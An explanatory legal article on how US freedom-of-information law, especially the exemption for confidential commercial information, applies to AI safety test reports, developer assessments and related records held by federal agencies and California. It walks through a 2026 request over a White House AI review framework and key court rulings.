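# Freedom-of-information exemptions for AI safety assessments held by governments

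## What AI safety records do governments hold, and how does a request for them work?

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which the US Congress passed in 1966, lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records. The agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. Since 2024 federal officials have had agreements to test AI models from leading developers, often before the public could use them, and in 2026 they began to decide who could use some models. The resulting records include test reports, letters, memoranda and material the companies handed over. California also collects risk assessments under state law. How much of this the public can read depends on FOIA, similar state laws, and how courts apply exemptions written long before the technology existed.

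### One request, from letter to court

On August 3, 2026, the White House told reporters that it had finished a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced AI models before their release, but it would not say what was in it. Four days later Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, wrote to the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) and Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the Treasury, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls. Its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) asked for the framework's full text, the companies taking part, and the legal authority behind it. It also asked about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse where government and industry coordinate on software vulnerabilities. The group was requesting the rules for assessing models, but a request for a model's test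 results would go through the same steps.

An agency has 20 working days to answer a request, or up to 30 in "unusual circumstances". A requester can ask for expedited processing, which moves the request ahead of others, by showing a "compelling need". One way to do this is to show that the requester's main activity is spreading information and that there is an urgent reason to inform the public about something the government is doing. The agency has 10 calendar days to decide whether to expedite the request. Protect Democracy cited two earlier court decisions that spreading information was its main activity. It also asked the agencies to waive their fees.

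The *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany* (2026), sworn by the lawyer who signed the letters, describes the replies. On the tenth day, ONCD sent a tracking number and said its answer would take "more than 20 days due to limited resources", but it did not rule on expedited processing or fees. OSTP's records office replied that it could not accept a request sent as an attachment and asked for the text in the body of an email. BIS and the Treasury had not acknowledged the letters by September 1.

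The next step is an administrative appeal, in which the requester asks the agency to reconsider. A requester normally has to appeal before suing, unless the agency misses its deadline. El-Mallawany treated ONCD's email as a refusal to expedite, appealed on August 18, and got no answer. On September 1 Protect Democracy sued in the federal district court in Washington and asked for a preliminary injunction. The ordinary 20 working days, counted from August 7, did not end until September 4. But a court can also review an agency's failure to rule on expedition, and the deadline for that ruling had passed two weeks before the suit.

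Once a case reaches court, the agency is in a weaker position than government defendants usually are. Under the statute, reproduced in the National Security Archive's *The Freedom of Information Act*, the judge decides the case afresh ("de novo") and may read the disputed records in private. The agency bears the burden of proof. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press's *Standard of Review* explains that judges do not defer to the agency's earlier decision.

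The government's burden is lighter in practice than it sounds, because judges often decide these cases on written statements from officials. A Justice Department guide collects rulings in which courts accepted such statements because they were reasonably specific, the information logically fitted the exemption, and nothing in the record contradicted them or suggested bad faith. Requesters will struggle to contradict these statements because they haven't seen the documents.

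The main tool for narrowing that gap is the Vaughn index, named after the 1973 case *Vaughn v. Rosen*. In it, the agency describes each record it is withholding and names the exemption it relies on, so that the requester can dispute specific claims and a judge can assess them. Requesters often ask for an index in their first letter, as Protect Democracy did, but agencies rarely have to provide one before a lawsuit. ONCD produced its index on October 30, along with a letter refusing to release any of the 30 records it had found. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), one entry is a seven-page Word document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" and dated July 31, 2026, which ONCD withheld under Exemptions 1, 3 and 5. Protect Democracy therefore learned basic details about the framework and which legal arguments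 it would have to beat, even though ONCD released none of the records.

### Four kinds of record

The records at issue differ in who wrote them and who holds them, and both facts affect what a requester can get.

| Kind of record | What it is | Who holds it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer assessment | A risk assessment or test result that an AI company produced and gave to a government | CAISI and other federal agencies, where a developer has shared one |
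| Government evaluation | A test that officials ran on a model, and their report on it | CAISI and the agencies that test with it |
| Correspondence and terms of access | Agreements, emails and minutes, and letters on who may release or use a model | Commerce (including BIS and CAISI), ONCD, OSTP, Treasury |
| State filing | A document that a state law requires a developer to submit | In California, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) |

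The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, is the federal government's main office for testing AI models. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is in the Commerce Department. Requests for CAISI's records go to NIST's FOIA office.

Its access to models rests on voluntary agreements with five developers. The first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* described memoranda of understanding under which the institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after release and send back suggestions on safety. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. A spokesperson said the two older agreements were continuing under updated memoranda, according to Axios' *U.S.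 ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see the model's underlying capabilities. Officials from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. A report on what an unreleased model does without its safeguards is among the most sensitive records in this field, for the company and possibly for national security.

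CAISI publishes some of its work. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* summarized a joint test with the British AI Safety Institute in December 2024 and linked to a longer technical report. NIST has also published an assessment of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, which anyone can download, so CAISI did not need the developer's cooperation to test it and had less reason to withhold the results. That assessment is therefore weak evidence about whether a report on an unreleased American model would be made public.

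It is harder to tell how many developer assessments the federal government has. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* noted that the testing depends on developers sharing information with CAISI, but neither of NIST's announcements lists the documents exchanged.

Requesters have sought correspondence for longer than any other kind of record. In April 2024 the journalist Todd Feathers asked NIST for the agendas and minutes of the AI Safety Institute Consortium, a body of outside organizations working with the institute (*AISIC meeting minutes and agendas*, 2024). NIST sent documents, and the request is now marked complete. A year later the conservative legal group Alliance Defending Freedom asked for messages between institute staff and consortium members that contained words such as "misinformation" or "harmful bias" (ADF, 2025).

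The letters of 2026 have higher stakes. On June 12 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control directive that led to the worldwide suspension of its two most advanced models. Commerce later let a select group of organizations use one of the models, but did not publish the list of organizations. The directive and the list both belong to this third kind of record.

FOIA does not apply to state governments. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires developers to send confidential filings to Cal OES, and anyone requesting those filings has to use the California Public Records Act (CPRA).

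### Which bodies and which records FOIA covers

FOIA applies only to an "agency", and only some White House units qualify. *The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA)*, a legal overview for Congress (Barczewski, 2024), explains that courts exempt units whose sole function is to advise and assist the President, but not those that wield substantial authority independently of the President. Under that test, courts have found that the Office of Management and Budget is subject to FOIA, while the National Security Council and the Council of Economic Advisers are not.

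Both White House offices in the 2026 suit answer FOIA requests. ONCD proposed its first FOIA regulations in the Federal Register (2026) on March 31, a few months before the AI framework existed. In an earlier FOIA case involving OSTP, a federal appeals court held in 2016 that storing the director's work emails in a private account did not stop them from being agency records.

Officials have some control over what the public can request because they decide which offices receive a record. FOIA does not cover a memo about a dangerous model that stays inside the National Security Council. If the council sends a copy to the Commerce Department, a requester can at least argue that Commerce now has a record of its own.

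Whether that argument works depends on the meaning of "agency record", which the Supreme Court set out in *Department of Justice v. Tax Analysts* (1989). The agency must have created or obtained the material, and must control it when the request arrives. It does not matter that an outsider wrote it, so a developer assessment in CAISI's files can qualify. To judge control, the federal appeals court in Washington looks at four things:

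- whether the author meant to keep control of the document or give it up;
- whether the agency can use and dispose of it as it sees fit;
- how far agency staff have read it or relied on it;
- how far the document has become part of the agency's files.

A developer can probably keep an assessment beyond the reach of FOIA by letting CAISI's staff read it on the company's own system without saving a copy. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), the Supreme Court held that FOIA covers records an agency has "in fact obtained", not those it merely could have obtained, so the assessment would probably not be covered even if CAISI had a right to demand it. A requester could argue otherwise, because the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., once treated data held by a third party as agency records on the ground that the agency had "constructive control" of them. A report that CAISI's staff wrote after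 reading the assessment would be an agency record either way, but FOIA does not require them to write one. If they give their feedback by phone and take no notes, there will be no record of it to request.

### The nine exemptions

Even if a document is an agency record, the agency may withhold it under one of nine exemptions, though the exemptions do not by themselves require it to. The table lists all nine, with each one's share of the exemptions that agencies cited in fiscal 2025, from the Justice Department's *2025 Annual FOIA Report Summary* (2026). Exemptions 1, 3, 4 and 5, in bold, are the ones relevant to AI safety records.

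| Exemption | What it covers | Share of citations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **1** | **Classified information on national defense or foreign policy** | **0.21%** |
| 2 | Internal personnel rules and practices | 0.11% |
| **3** | **Information that another federal law protects from disclosure** | **7.11%** |
| **4** | **Trade secrets, and confidential commercial or financial information obtained from a person or company** | **0.68%** |
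| **5** | **Memoranda and letters within or between agencies that a legal privilege protects, such as drafts and legal advice** | **6.03%** |
| 6 | Personnel, medical and similar files whose release would invade someone's privacy | 36.02% |
| 7 | Law enforcement records, on any of six grounds | 49.82% |
| 8 | Reports on the supervision of banks and other financial institutions | 0.02% |
| 9 | Geological and geophysical data about wells | 0.01% |

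Exemption 4 most naturally fits a developer assessment, and the Supreme Court's 2019 *Argus Leader* decision made it easier to claim. Agencies rarely cite it in FOIA work as a whole. The privacy and law enforcement exemptions account for about 86% of citations, and the Department of Homeland Security alone received 60% of all requests.

The government-wide success rate is therefore a poor guide for anyone requesting AI records. When agencies reviewed records for exemptions in fiscal 2025, they released everything in 19% of cases, released part of the material in 75%, and refused outright in 6%. ONCD withheld all 30 records, which is unusual by comparison, but those figures come mostly from very different kinds of requests.

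### Backlog and delay

Federal agencies received 1,707,197 requests in fiscal 2025, a record and 14% more than the year before. They ended the year with 339,671 requests past the legal deadline, up 27%. A simple request took about 49 days on average. Agencies ruled on 91% of requests for expedited processing within the 10 days allowed, but the average ruling took 25 days, so some of the rest must have taken far longer. Appeals took 94 days on average, and the number overdue more than doubled.

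Full-time FOIA staffing, by contrast, fell 16% across 25 large agencies, according to *The Freedom of Information Act Ombudsman 2026 Report for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) from OGIS, the federal office that mediates FOIA disputes. The Commerce Department's full-time FOIA staff fell from 89 to 66, while its backlog grew from 1,410 requests to 1,968.

NIST's queue matters most for CAISI's records. NIST had 216 overdue requests at the end of 2024, according to the Commerce Department's *Fiscal Year 2025 Quarter 1* (2025). From April to June 2026, it had 275 overdue requests and processed only 35 requests, according to the department's *Fiscal Year 2026 Quarter 3* (2026). At that pace, clearing the backlog would take almost two years. BIS, which issued the June directive, had 180 overdue requests but processed 71, so it would clear its backlog in about a third of the time.

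Many reporters have stopped using FOIA for anything with a shorter deadline than a book, according to Adam Marshall, a lawyer who litigates requests for journalists, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* (2026). AI policy moves faster than most subjects they cover. For example, Commerce issued its directive to Anthropic on June 12 and withdrew it on June 30. Even if the agency had met its deadline, someone who requested the legal basis on the first day could have waited until around July 14 for an answer, two weeks after the restriction ended.

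El-Mallawany similarly told the court that the records would lose much of their value if they arrived after Congress debated renewing the cybersecurity law that GOLD EAGLE appeared to rely on. The law was due to expire on September 30. El-Mallawany was arguing for a litigant who wanted the records quickly, but the dates are not in dispute.

Some records stay useful longer than others. A list of the organizations allowed to use a restricted model is most useful while the restriction lasts. A memo on the government's legal authority stays useful for as long as officials rely on that authority. Test results fall in between. After two years the developer will probably have replaced the model, so the results can no longer help anyone decide whether to use it, though they would still show how carefully the government tested it. By then the developer would also find it harder to argue that releasing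 the results could hurt its business.

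## When is a developer's own assessment "confidential" under Exemption 4?

From 1974, an agency that wanted to withhold a company's records under Exemption 4 usually had to show that releasing them would badly damage the company's competitive position. The Supreme Court removed that requirement in 2019. A developer's assessment can now qualify if it contains commercial information that the developer keeps private, so disputes have shifted to what counts as commercial and private.

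### The text of the exemption

Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and what lawyers call confidential commercial information. To withhold information under the second category, an agency must prove that the information is "commercial or financial", that it was obtained from a "person" (which includes a company but not the federal government), and that it is "privileged or confidential".

FOIA does not define "trade secret", and courts have used two definitions, according to FOIA Wiki's *Exemption 4*. The older one comes from the Restatement of Torts, a summary of American common law. It covers almost any secret a business uses that gives it an edge over competitors, and the Justice Department calls it broad. In 1983 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, adopted a narrower definition in *Public Citizen Health Research Group v. FDA*. It defines a trade secret as a commercially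 valuable plan, formula, process or device that a company uses to make its goods and that took innovation or substantial effort to develop.

The recipe for training a model would fit either definition. A test score fits the narrower definition poorly because it describes the finished product and reveals little about how the company made it. Most arguments over developer assessments will therefore be about the second branch.

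### From promises to competitive harm

FOIA doesn't define "confidential" either. The Department of Justice's guidance for federal agencies, *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* (2019), recounts how the meaning changed. In FOIA's first years, courts mostly asked whether the government had promised to keep the information secret, or whether the company customarily kept it private and the government had agreed to do the same.

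The D.C. Circuit replaced those tests in *National Parks & Conservation Association v. Morton* (1974). Relying on FOIA's legislative history, the court held that information was confidential if disclosure would probably either make it harder for the government to get necessary information in the future or cause substantial harm to the submitter's competitive position. Other courts followed, and *National Parks* was the leading case for 45 years.

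The D.C. Circuit narrowed its own *National Parks* test in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992). A consortium of utilities had written safety reports on nuclear plants and given them to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The court kept the test, mainly out of respect for precedent, but limited it to information that companies had to submit. If a company had submitted information voluntarily, the agency only had to show that the company did not customarily release it to the public.

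Those nuclear reports closely resemble developer assessments, because an industry had studied the dangers of its own technology and voluntarily shared the results with a government body. AI developers give material to CAISI under voluntary agreements, so *Critical Mass* would have protected much of it in the federal courts in Washington even before the 2019 decision. That decision therefore changed less for these records than its reputation suggests.

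Since 2019, the meaning of "confidential" has not depended on whether the developer had a choice about sharing its assessment. Under the old law, a requester could have argued that a developer isn't really acting voluntarily when officials may decide who can use its model, as they began to do in 2026. If a judge had agreed, the agency would have had to prove competitive harm.

### The *Argus Leader* decision

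The case that ended the harm test, *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, began when a reporter at the *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, was looking into possible fraud in the food-stamp program. The paper asked the Department of Agriculture for the name and address of every store that accepted food stamps, and for each store's yearly food-stamp payments over five years. The department released the names and addresses of more than 321,000 stores but withheld the payment amounts under Exemptions 3 and 4.

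An appeals court rejected the Exemption 3 claim in 2014, which left Exemption 4. At a two-day trial, witnesses from three store chains and a grocers' association testified that stores kept these figures to themselves, and the department argued that competitors would exploit them. The judge found the predicted harm speculative and ordered the department to release the data. The department did not appeal, but the Food Marketing Institute, a trade group for grocers, intervened to challenge the order. It lost in the appeals court in 2018 and took the case to the Supreme Court.

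The Supreme Court ruled for the grocers on June 24, 2019. The Department of Justice's *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* details the reasoning of Justice Gorsuch, who wrote for six justices. He found in dictionaries of the period that "confidential" ordinarily meant "private" or "secret" when Congress passed FOIA in 1966. He drew two possible conditions from these definitions: the owner customarily keeps the information private or closely held, and the recipient gives some assurance of secrecy. He found no mention of substantial competitive harm in the dictionaries or the early cases, and called *National Parks* a relic of a "bygone era of statutory construction".

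As a fallback, the newspaper argued that "confidential commercial information" was an established legal term that already implied competitive harm. The majority answered that the phrase doesn't appear in the statute. The newspaper also argued that Congress had endorsed *National Parks* by using similar wording in later laws, but those laws could not show what Congress meant in 1966. Finally, the newspaper relied on the courts' long practice of reading FOIA's exemptions narrowly. The majority said that an exemption should get a "fair reading", and that judges could not add limits that the text lacks.

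Under the new rule, commercial or financial information is confidential "at least where" its owner has "customarily and actually treated" it as private and has given it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The first condition is always necessary. The Court wrote "at least" because it left open whether the second is too. It did not need to decide, since the Department of Agriculture had long promised stores that it would keep their figures secret.

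Justice Breyer, joined by Justices Ginsburg and Sotomayor, agreed that the harm requirement in *National Parks* was too strict but would have kept a weaker one. He wanted a third condition, that release would cause "genuine harm to the owner's economic or business interests". He reasoned that people file FOIA requests for information they can't find elsewhere, so a company's secrecy alone could not justify withholding it. Otherwise, a law for examining dealings between government and business could not be used "whenever government and business wish it so". Breyer also thought that embarrassment alone should not count as harm, and he would have sent the case back for a finding on harm.

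The difference between the two opinions could be large for an AI developer. Suppose an assessment records that a company's staff found a serious flaw and took three weeks to fix it. Under the majority's test, the agency need only show that the information is commercial and that the company keeps such information private. Breyer's test would also require the agency to explain how the release would cost the company money.

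Senators from both parties introduced a bill in 2019 to restore the harm test, but Congress did not pass it. Deepa Varadarajan, a law professor at Georgia State University, describes the bill in *Narrowing FOIA's Exemption for Business Secrets* (2024) and criticizes the Court's test as too deferential to companies' own habits of secrecy. Some inquiry into harm has returned through the foreseeable-harm rule, a separate requirement that Congress added in 2016, after the newspaper had made its request.

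### Does the government have to promise secrecy?

In its October 2019 guidance, the Department of Justice told agencies to stop asking about competitive harm. It advised them to consider both of the Court's conditions as good practice, even though the second might be unnecessary.

An agency can give an express assurance in a letter to the company, a notice on its website or a regulation. If the company also keeps the information private, the information is confidential. Circumstances can also imply an assurance. For this, the department drew on *Department of Justice v. Landano* (1993), in which the Supreme Court considered when the FBI could treat a source as confidential without an express promise. For business records, this means looking at how the agency has handled similar information before. An agency that has protected a certain kind of record for years has implicitly assured companies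 that it will continue to do so.

The same approach can work against a company. If an agency announces that it will publish what it receives, the information stops being confidential when the company submits it. A company also can't normally expect secrecy for a kind of record that the agency has released before, unless the agency promised secrecy. The price the government pays a supplier reflects the government's own conduct, which weakens any claim that the price was supposed to stay private.

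A written promise from CAISI to keep a developer's documents secret would clearly be an express assurance. Without one, a requester could argue that developers should expect publication because CAISI has published reports on models, including one on its joint test of OpenAI's o1 in 2024. But CAISI wrote those reports itself, so they are weak evidence of how it treats documents that a company wrote.

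The argument may not matter much. According to the law-firm page *Freedom of Information Act (FOIA)*, multiple courts since *Argus Leader* have held that a submitter does not need any assurance from the government. If other judges agree, whether an assessment is confidential will depend on the developer's own conduct.

Developers can also share their results to some extent without losing protection. The Supreme Court's phrase was "closely held", and in *Landano* the justices accepted that people can speak in confidence even when they know a limited group will hear what they say. A company that shows an assessment to outside testers under a nondisclosure agreement can therefore still plausibly claim to keep it private.

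### What makes information "commercial"

Requesters now dispute whether information is "commercial" because the "confidential" requirement has become so easy to satisfy. *Argus Leader* did not change what "commercial" means, and until recently few people had reason to argue about it.

The most important case so far concerned records about federal execution drugs. In 2019 the Justice Department announced that it would resume executions using pentobarbital. Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), a watchdog group, asked the Bureau of Prisons for records about how it bought the drug. The bureau withheld the names of its suppliers, along with prices, quantities, expiration dates and other details that might identify them. It argued that the names were commercial because suppliers could face harassment and lose business if the public learned who they were.

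The D.C. Circuit rejected that argument in *Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington v. Department of Justice* (2023). Information must be commercial "in and of itself", meaning it must concern the exchange of goods or services or the making of a profit. It is not enough that disclosure would have bad commercial consequences. Judge Pillard contrasted Exemption 4 with Exemptions 6 and 7, where Congress expressly made the effects of disclosure part of the test. She wrote that if possible damage to a company's reputation made information commercial, a contractor and an agency could hide almost anything by agreeing to keep it secret.

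The court also faulted the bureau's argument for withholding the contract details. The bureau had said that suppliers kept their identities private and that the details could reveal those identities, but not that suppliers kept each detail private. The D.C. Circuit held that the bureau therefore had to show how each detail could reveal a supplier's identity. Likewise, an agency that withheld the date of an AI test because it might reveal a company's release schedule would have to show how the date could reveal it.

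CREW won its appeal but did not get the names. When the case returned to the trial court, Judge Friedrich ruled in March 2024 that the names were commercial. According to the Department of Justice's summary, the judge reasoned that a name in a government contract can't be separated from the sale that the contract records. The judge also accepted the bureau's explanation of how someone could identify suppliers by comparing the contract details with public information, according to FOIA Advisor's *Court opinion issued Mar. 31, 2024*. The appeals court's definition still stands, but the second ruling shows that an agency can often satisfy it by giving a fuller explanation.

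In *Center for Investigative Reporting v. United States Department of Labor* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, gave requesters a more lasting win. Reporters had asked for forms on which federal contractors listed their employees by job category, sex and race. The Labor Department released the forms of companies that did not object, but withheld 16,755 forms filed by 4,141 companies that did.

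The judges said that information is commercial if a company made it to be bought and sold, or if it describes an exchange of goods or services for profit. The second kind includes sales figures, prices, customer lists, contract terms and descriptions of the products on sale. It also includes forecasts, so information can qualify before a company has sold anything.

The workforce forms fell outside both groups. The department's best example was Allied Universal, a security company that sells hours of guards' time. The department argued that the number of guards shows how many hours the company can sell. The judges replied that this also depends on schedules, wages and overheads, which the forms did not include. They found the link to actual sales too indirect, even with several years of forms. The department also argued that diverse companies compete better, but the judges found that this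 did not mean the diversity figures described trade.

The trial judge in that case had ordered release for a different reason, that the data had no commercial value and would not hurt the companies. The Ninth Circuit declined to adopt that reasoning, because nothing in Exemption 4 requires value or competitive harm. So a developer doesn't have to show that rivals could profit from its assessment, but it also can't make the assessment commercial just by showing that publication would drive away customers. The judges added that a company's for-profit status is irrelevant because "commercial" describes the information, not its owner, so an AI developer with a charitable mission is treated like any other.

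The appeals court issued its final order on December 29, 2025, and the two sides then agreed on dates for releasing the forms, according to Seyfarth's *Federal Contractor EEO‑1 Reports Set for February Release After FOIA Litigation* (2026). By then the data was six to ten years old.

FOIA lets requesters sue where they live or have their main place of business, where the records are, or in Washington, D.C. The Ninth Circuit and the D.C. Circuit define "commercial" in nearly the same way, and the Ninth Circuit quoted the D.C. Circuit's opinion repeatedly. But under older D.C. Circuit cases, courts also consider whether the submitter has a "commercial interest" in the information, which is a looser test. A requester in California, which is in the Ninth Circuit, might therefore do slightly better by suing there over a record only indirectly connected to sales.

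### Is a finding that a model can help build a weapon commercial?

Developers test whether their models could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. If a model could, that is probably the finding in an assessment that the public would most want to know. The case law offers some support both for treating such a finding as confidential and for disclosing it.

A developer would first cite *Public Citizen*, a 1983 case about medical devices. Manufacturers had given the Food and Drug Administration data on the health and safety record of their products, and the D.C. Circuit held that the data was commercial information. The data described the products, and the manufacturers needed it to get permission to sell them. In the CREW case, the D.C. Circuit cited that decision with approval and said that commercial information includes reports on a product's "favorable or unfavorable attributes".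 It also cited an earlier stage of the *Critical Mass* litigation, in which it had found the nuclear safety reports commercial.

On that reasoning, a model is a product and its ability to help with a weapon is an unfavorable attribute. The comparison with medical devices has become closer since officials began restricting access to some models. A test result that could affect whether a company may sell its model clearly has a commercial function, even if nobody would pay for the result itself. The biology skills that worry officials may also attract drug companies, so a high score can indicate the model's value to customers.

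A requester would reply that such a finding is not commercial because it describes what a criminal might do with the model. It contains nothing about prices, customers or sales, and helping with weapons is not a service the developer offers. In 2021 a federal judge in New York ruled that consumers' complaints about the effects of Juul e-cigarettes were not commercial, even though they concerned a product on the market, as Varadarajan notes. A finding that a model could help someone hurt others is arguably no more commercial than those complaints.

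The requester could also ask what the developer actually fears from disclosure. If it fears public alarm that would lead to lost customers or new laws, that fear does not make the information commercial under the CREW decision.

The developer has the stronger argument in the D.C. federal courts. Its assessment resembles the device data, which came from the company's own study of its product, more than the Juul complaints, which came from customers. *Public Citizen* binds trial judges in the D.C. Circuit, and the Ninth Circuit lists the same safety data among its examples of commercial information. To win, a requester would need to persuade a court that dangerous capabilities differ in kind from ordinary safety problems, and neither appeals court has given that idea much encouragement.

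The requester's argument is stronger for passages about the world rather than the model. An assessment might explain how hard it is to obtain a certain pathogen, or which steps in making a weapon amateurs usually fail at. That information would be the same if the company had no product. The government might still classify it and withhold it under Exemption 1, but it would have to defend that claim separately.

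### Applying the test to an assessment

A typical assessment mixes several kinds of information, and a court could reach different answers on each.

A developer can't claim that results it has already published are confidential. Companies often release a system card with a new model, which reports how they tested it and what they found, and the figures in it are public. When someone argues that public information has lost its protection, the D.C. Circuit requires them to point to specific published material that duplicates what the agency is withholding. If a system card gives an overall score, the scores on individual questions can stay secret, and so can the score of an earlier version of the model.

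This limits how useful FOIA is for checking a company's honesty, such as whether it told the government the same thing that it told the public. A researcher can get the government's copy where it matches the public document, but the company can claim that any differing figures are confidential because it never published them.

Unpublished scores will usually qualify for protection because they describe the product and the company has kept them private. A requester can dispute whether the company "customarily" does so. If a developer publishes its biology scores for every model it sells, that weakens its claim that it customarily keeps biology scores private. The developer would answer that it customarily keeps private the scores it leaves out, or those for models it hasn't released. Courts will have to choose how broadly to define the category. The D.C. Circuit has asked whether the owner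 keeps the withheld information "itself" private, which favors the developer's narrower definition.

Proving the custom should not be hard. In *Argus Leader*, evidence from three chains and a trade association was enough for more than 321,000 stores. There are far fewer leading AI developers, and a statement from each would take little effort. But if most of them published a certain kind of result, a requester could use the industry's practice against a company that did not.

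Many tests are public benchmarks, and a company can't claim that their questions are secret, even if its scores are. Developers have good reason to hide private test questions, because a model that has seen them in training can score well without having the skill being tested. A set of questions that a company built to sell or license would be commercial under the Ninth Circuit's first definition. If the company uses the questions only on its own models, it would have to argue that they reveal something about its product or business.

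The D.C. Circuit held in 1974 that a scientist's research designs, submitted with applications for federal grants, were not commercial because the scientist was not engaged in trade. A requester could cite that ruling to seek an AI company's test methods, but a company testing a product it plans to sell is much more like a maker of medical devices than a grant applicant. The company might even claim its methods as trade secrets. That claim is strongest if the company uses the tests to build the model, for example by training the model on its failures, because the D.C. Circuit's definition of a trade secret requires a direct link to production.

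Technical safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests and training that teaches a model to refuse them, are probably the best protected part of an assessment. They are components of the product, companies keep the details private, and a secret method of building one could be a trade secret under either definition. The strongest practical reason for secrecy is that the details would help people get around the safeguards, but that is not part of the Exemption 4 test. An agency could mention this risk, though it would still have to prove that the information is commercial and confidential, or find another exemption.

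Requesters can much more easily obtain descriptions of how a company manages safety, such as who can approve a release, how staff are trained, or what happened after an employee ignored a rule. In another 2021 ruling that Varadarajan cites, a New York federal judge held that information about a company's compliance program was not commercial. The information covered hiring, promotion and discipline, training materials, and the company's own analysis of misconduct. In 2020 a judge in Washington reached a similar result for the names of a project's team members in a research agreement with the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent. Privacy rules may still protect some names.

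The device and nuclear cases will mostly count against a requester who asks for everything about a model's dangers. A requester has a better argument that the information is not commercial if they ask how the company decided that the model was safe enough to release, who signed off, and whether anyone objected. That argument does not depend on how carefully the company has kept the information secret.

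## Does Exemption 4 cover tests that the government runs itself?

Exemption 4 usually doesn't cover tests that the government runs itself, because it requires commercial information to be "obtained from a person", and the federal government doesn't count as a person. When CAISI's staff test a model and record the results, they create the information themselves. The exemption may still cover a developer's secrets that appear in their report, and CAISI could gain extra power to withhold its results by signing a particular kind of research agreement.

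### The hearing-aid case

The closest precedent concerns hearing aids, which the Veterans Administration (VA) began evaluating in 1955 before buying them for veterans. Manufacturers sent free samples with their bids, and NIST's predecessor, the National Bureau of Standards, measured properties such as distortion. According to a Bureau report on a later year's program, the Bureau passed the raw data to a VA laboratory, which weighted the results and combined them into one score per model. The VA told each manufacturer the raw scores for its own products, but told nobody the combined scores or the formula behind them.

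In September 1967, two months after FOIA took effect, Consumers Union, the nonprofit that publishes *Consumer Reports*, asked for the raw scores, the combined scores and the formula. It did not get them, so it sued in federal court in New York. The VA relied on four exemptions, and Judge Croake rejected all of them in *Consumers Union of US, Inc. v. Veterans Admin* (1969).

Judge Croake noted that an earlier draft of Exemption 4 used the phrase "obtained from the public", and that a Senate committee changed "the public" to "a person" to make clear that agencies hold personal information about individuals. The Attorney General had suggested that the new wording also covered information that one part of the government got from another. Croake disagreed, because agencies could then make commercial information secret just by passing it among themselves with a promise of confidentiality.

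The remaining question was where the test scores came from. The VA had obtained only the hearing aids from manufacturers. Government staff had produced the data at public expense, using government equipment. Croake reasoned that if the VA had bought the hearing aids, nobody would doubt that the public could see the results, and that it should make no difference that the manufacturers had supplied them for free.

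The VA had also told manufacturers for years that the results were mainly for its own use. Croake did not think this made the scores confidential, because the VA had warned in its bidding documents for 1968 that it might lose control over their release.

Consumers Union still got only the raw scores. Croake believed a court could refuse to order the release of records that no exemption covered if the agency proved that release would do significantly more harm than good. He let the VA withhold the combined scores because buyers might assume the top-ranked model was best for everyone, when different kinds of hearing loss need different devices. He let it withhold the formula because manufacturers could use it to design hearing aids to do well on the test, and the VA would end up choosing among "government-type" models. Consumers Union appealed for the rest, but the federal appeals court in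 New York, in an opinion by Judge Anderson, dismissed the appeal as moot.

An agency could not count on the same leniency today. FOIA lets agencies withhold records only on the grounds it lists, and later courts have mostly declined to add a general weighing of harms.

### How far the comparison holds

A developer that gives CAISI access to a model is in much the same position as a manufacturer that sent in a hearing aid. CAISI's staff choose the tasks, run them and grade the answers. On Croake's reasoning, Exemption 4 does not cover the resulting success rate, even if the company would never have published it and CAISI promised to keep it private. One trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts, but this one follows closely from the wording of the exemption. *Argus Leader* doesn't undermine it, because the Supreme Court interpreted "confidential" in that case, not "obtained from a person".

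The VA's worry about its formula applies equally to AI test questions. Exemption 4 would not protect questions that CAISI's own staff wrote, so CAISI would need another exemption. If CAISI got the questions from an outside company that keeps them private, Exemption 4 might apply.

The comparison with hearing aids is weakest for unreleased models. Only the company and its chosen testers can test an unreleased model, or a released one with its safeguards removed. The hearing aids were on sale, so anyone with a laboratory could have tested them, and Croake relied on a similar point when he found that the scores did not appear to contain trade secrets.

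Croake read trade secrets as a separate category, to which the words "obtained from a person" do not apply. That reading could matter if CAISI's testers work out for themselves how a secret filter decides which requests to block. Even though the company told them nothing, it could argue that their description of the filter reveals a trade secret. It would struggle to argue this about a plain test score, at least in the D.C. Circuit, where a trade secret has to be something the company uses to make its product.

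A developer could also cite the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for officials to disclose certain business information without legal authority. The act covers what officials learn from an "examination or investigation", as well as what companies send them. Croake ruled that the hearing-aid scores fell outside the act, so he did not have to decide what happens when FOIA requires a release that the act appears to prohibit.

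### Official reports that contain company secrets

Exemption 4 applies to information, so a company's secret stays protected when an official copies it into a government report. A CAISI report might describe how the developer built the model, quote the developer's own assessment, or reproduce the company's comments on a draft. CAISI obtained all of that from a person and could withhold it if it is commercial and confidential, but the findings around it are still the government's.

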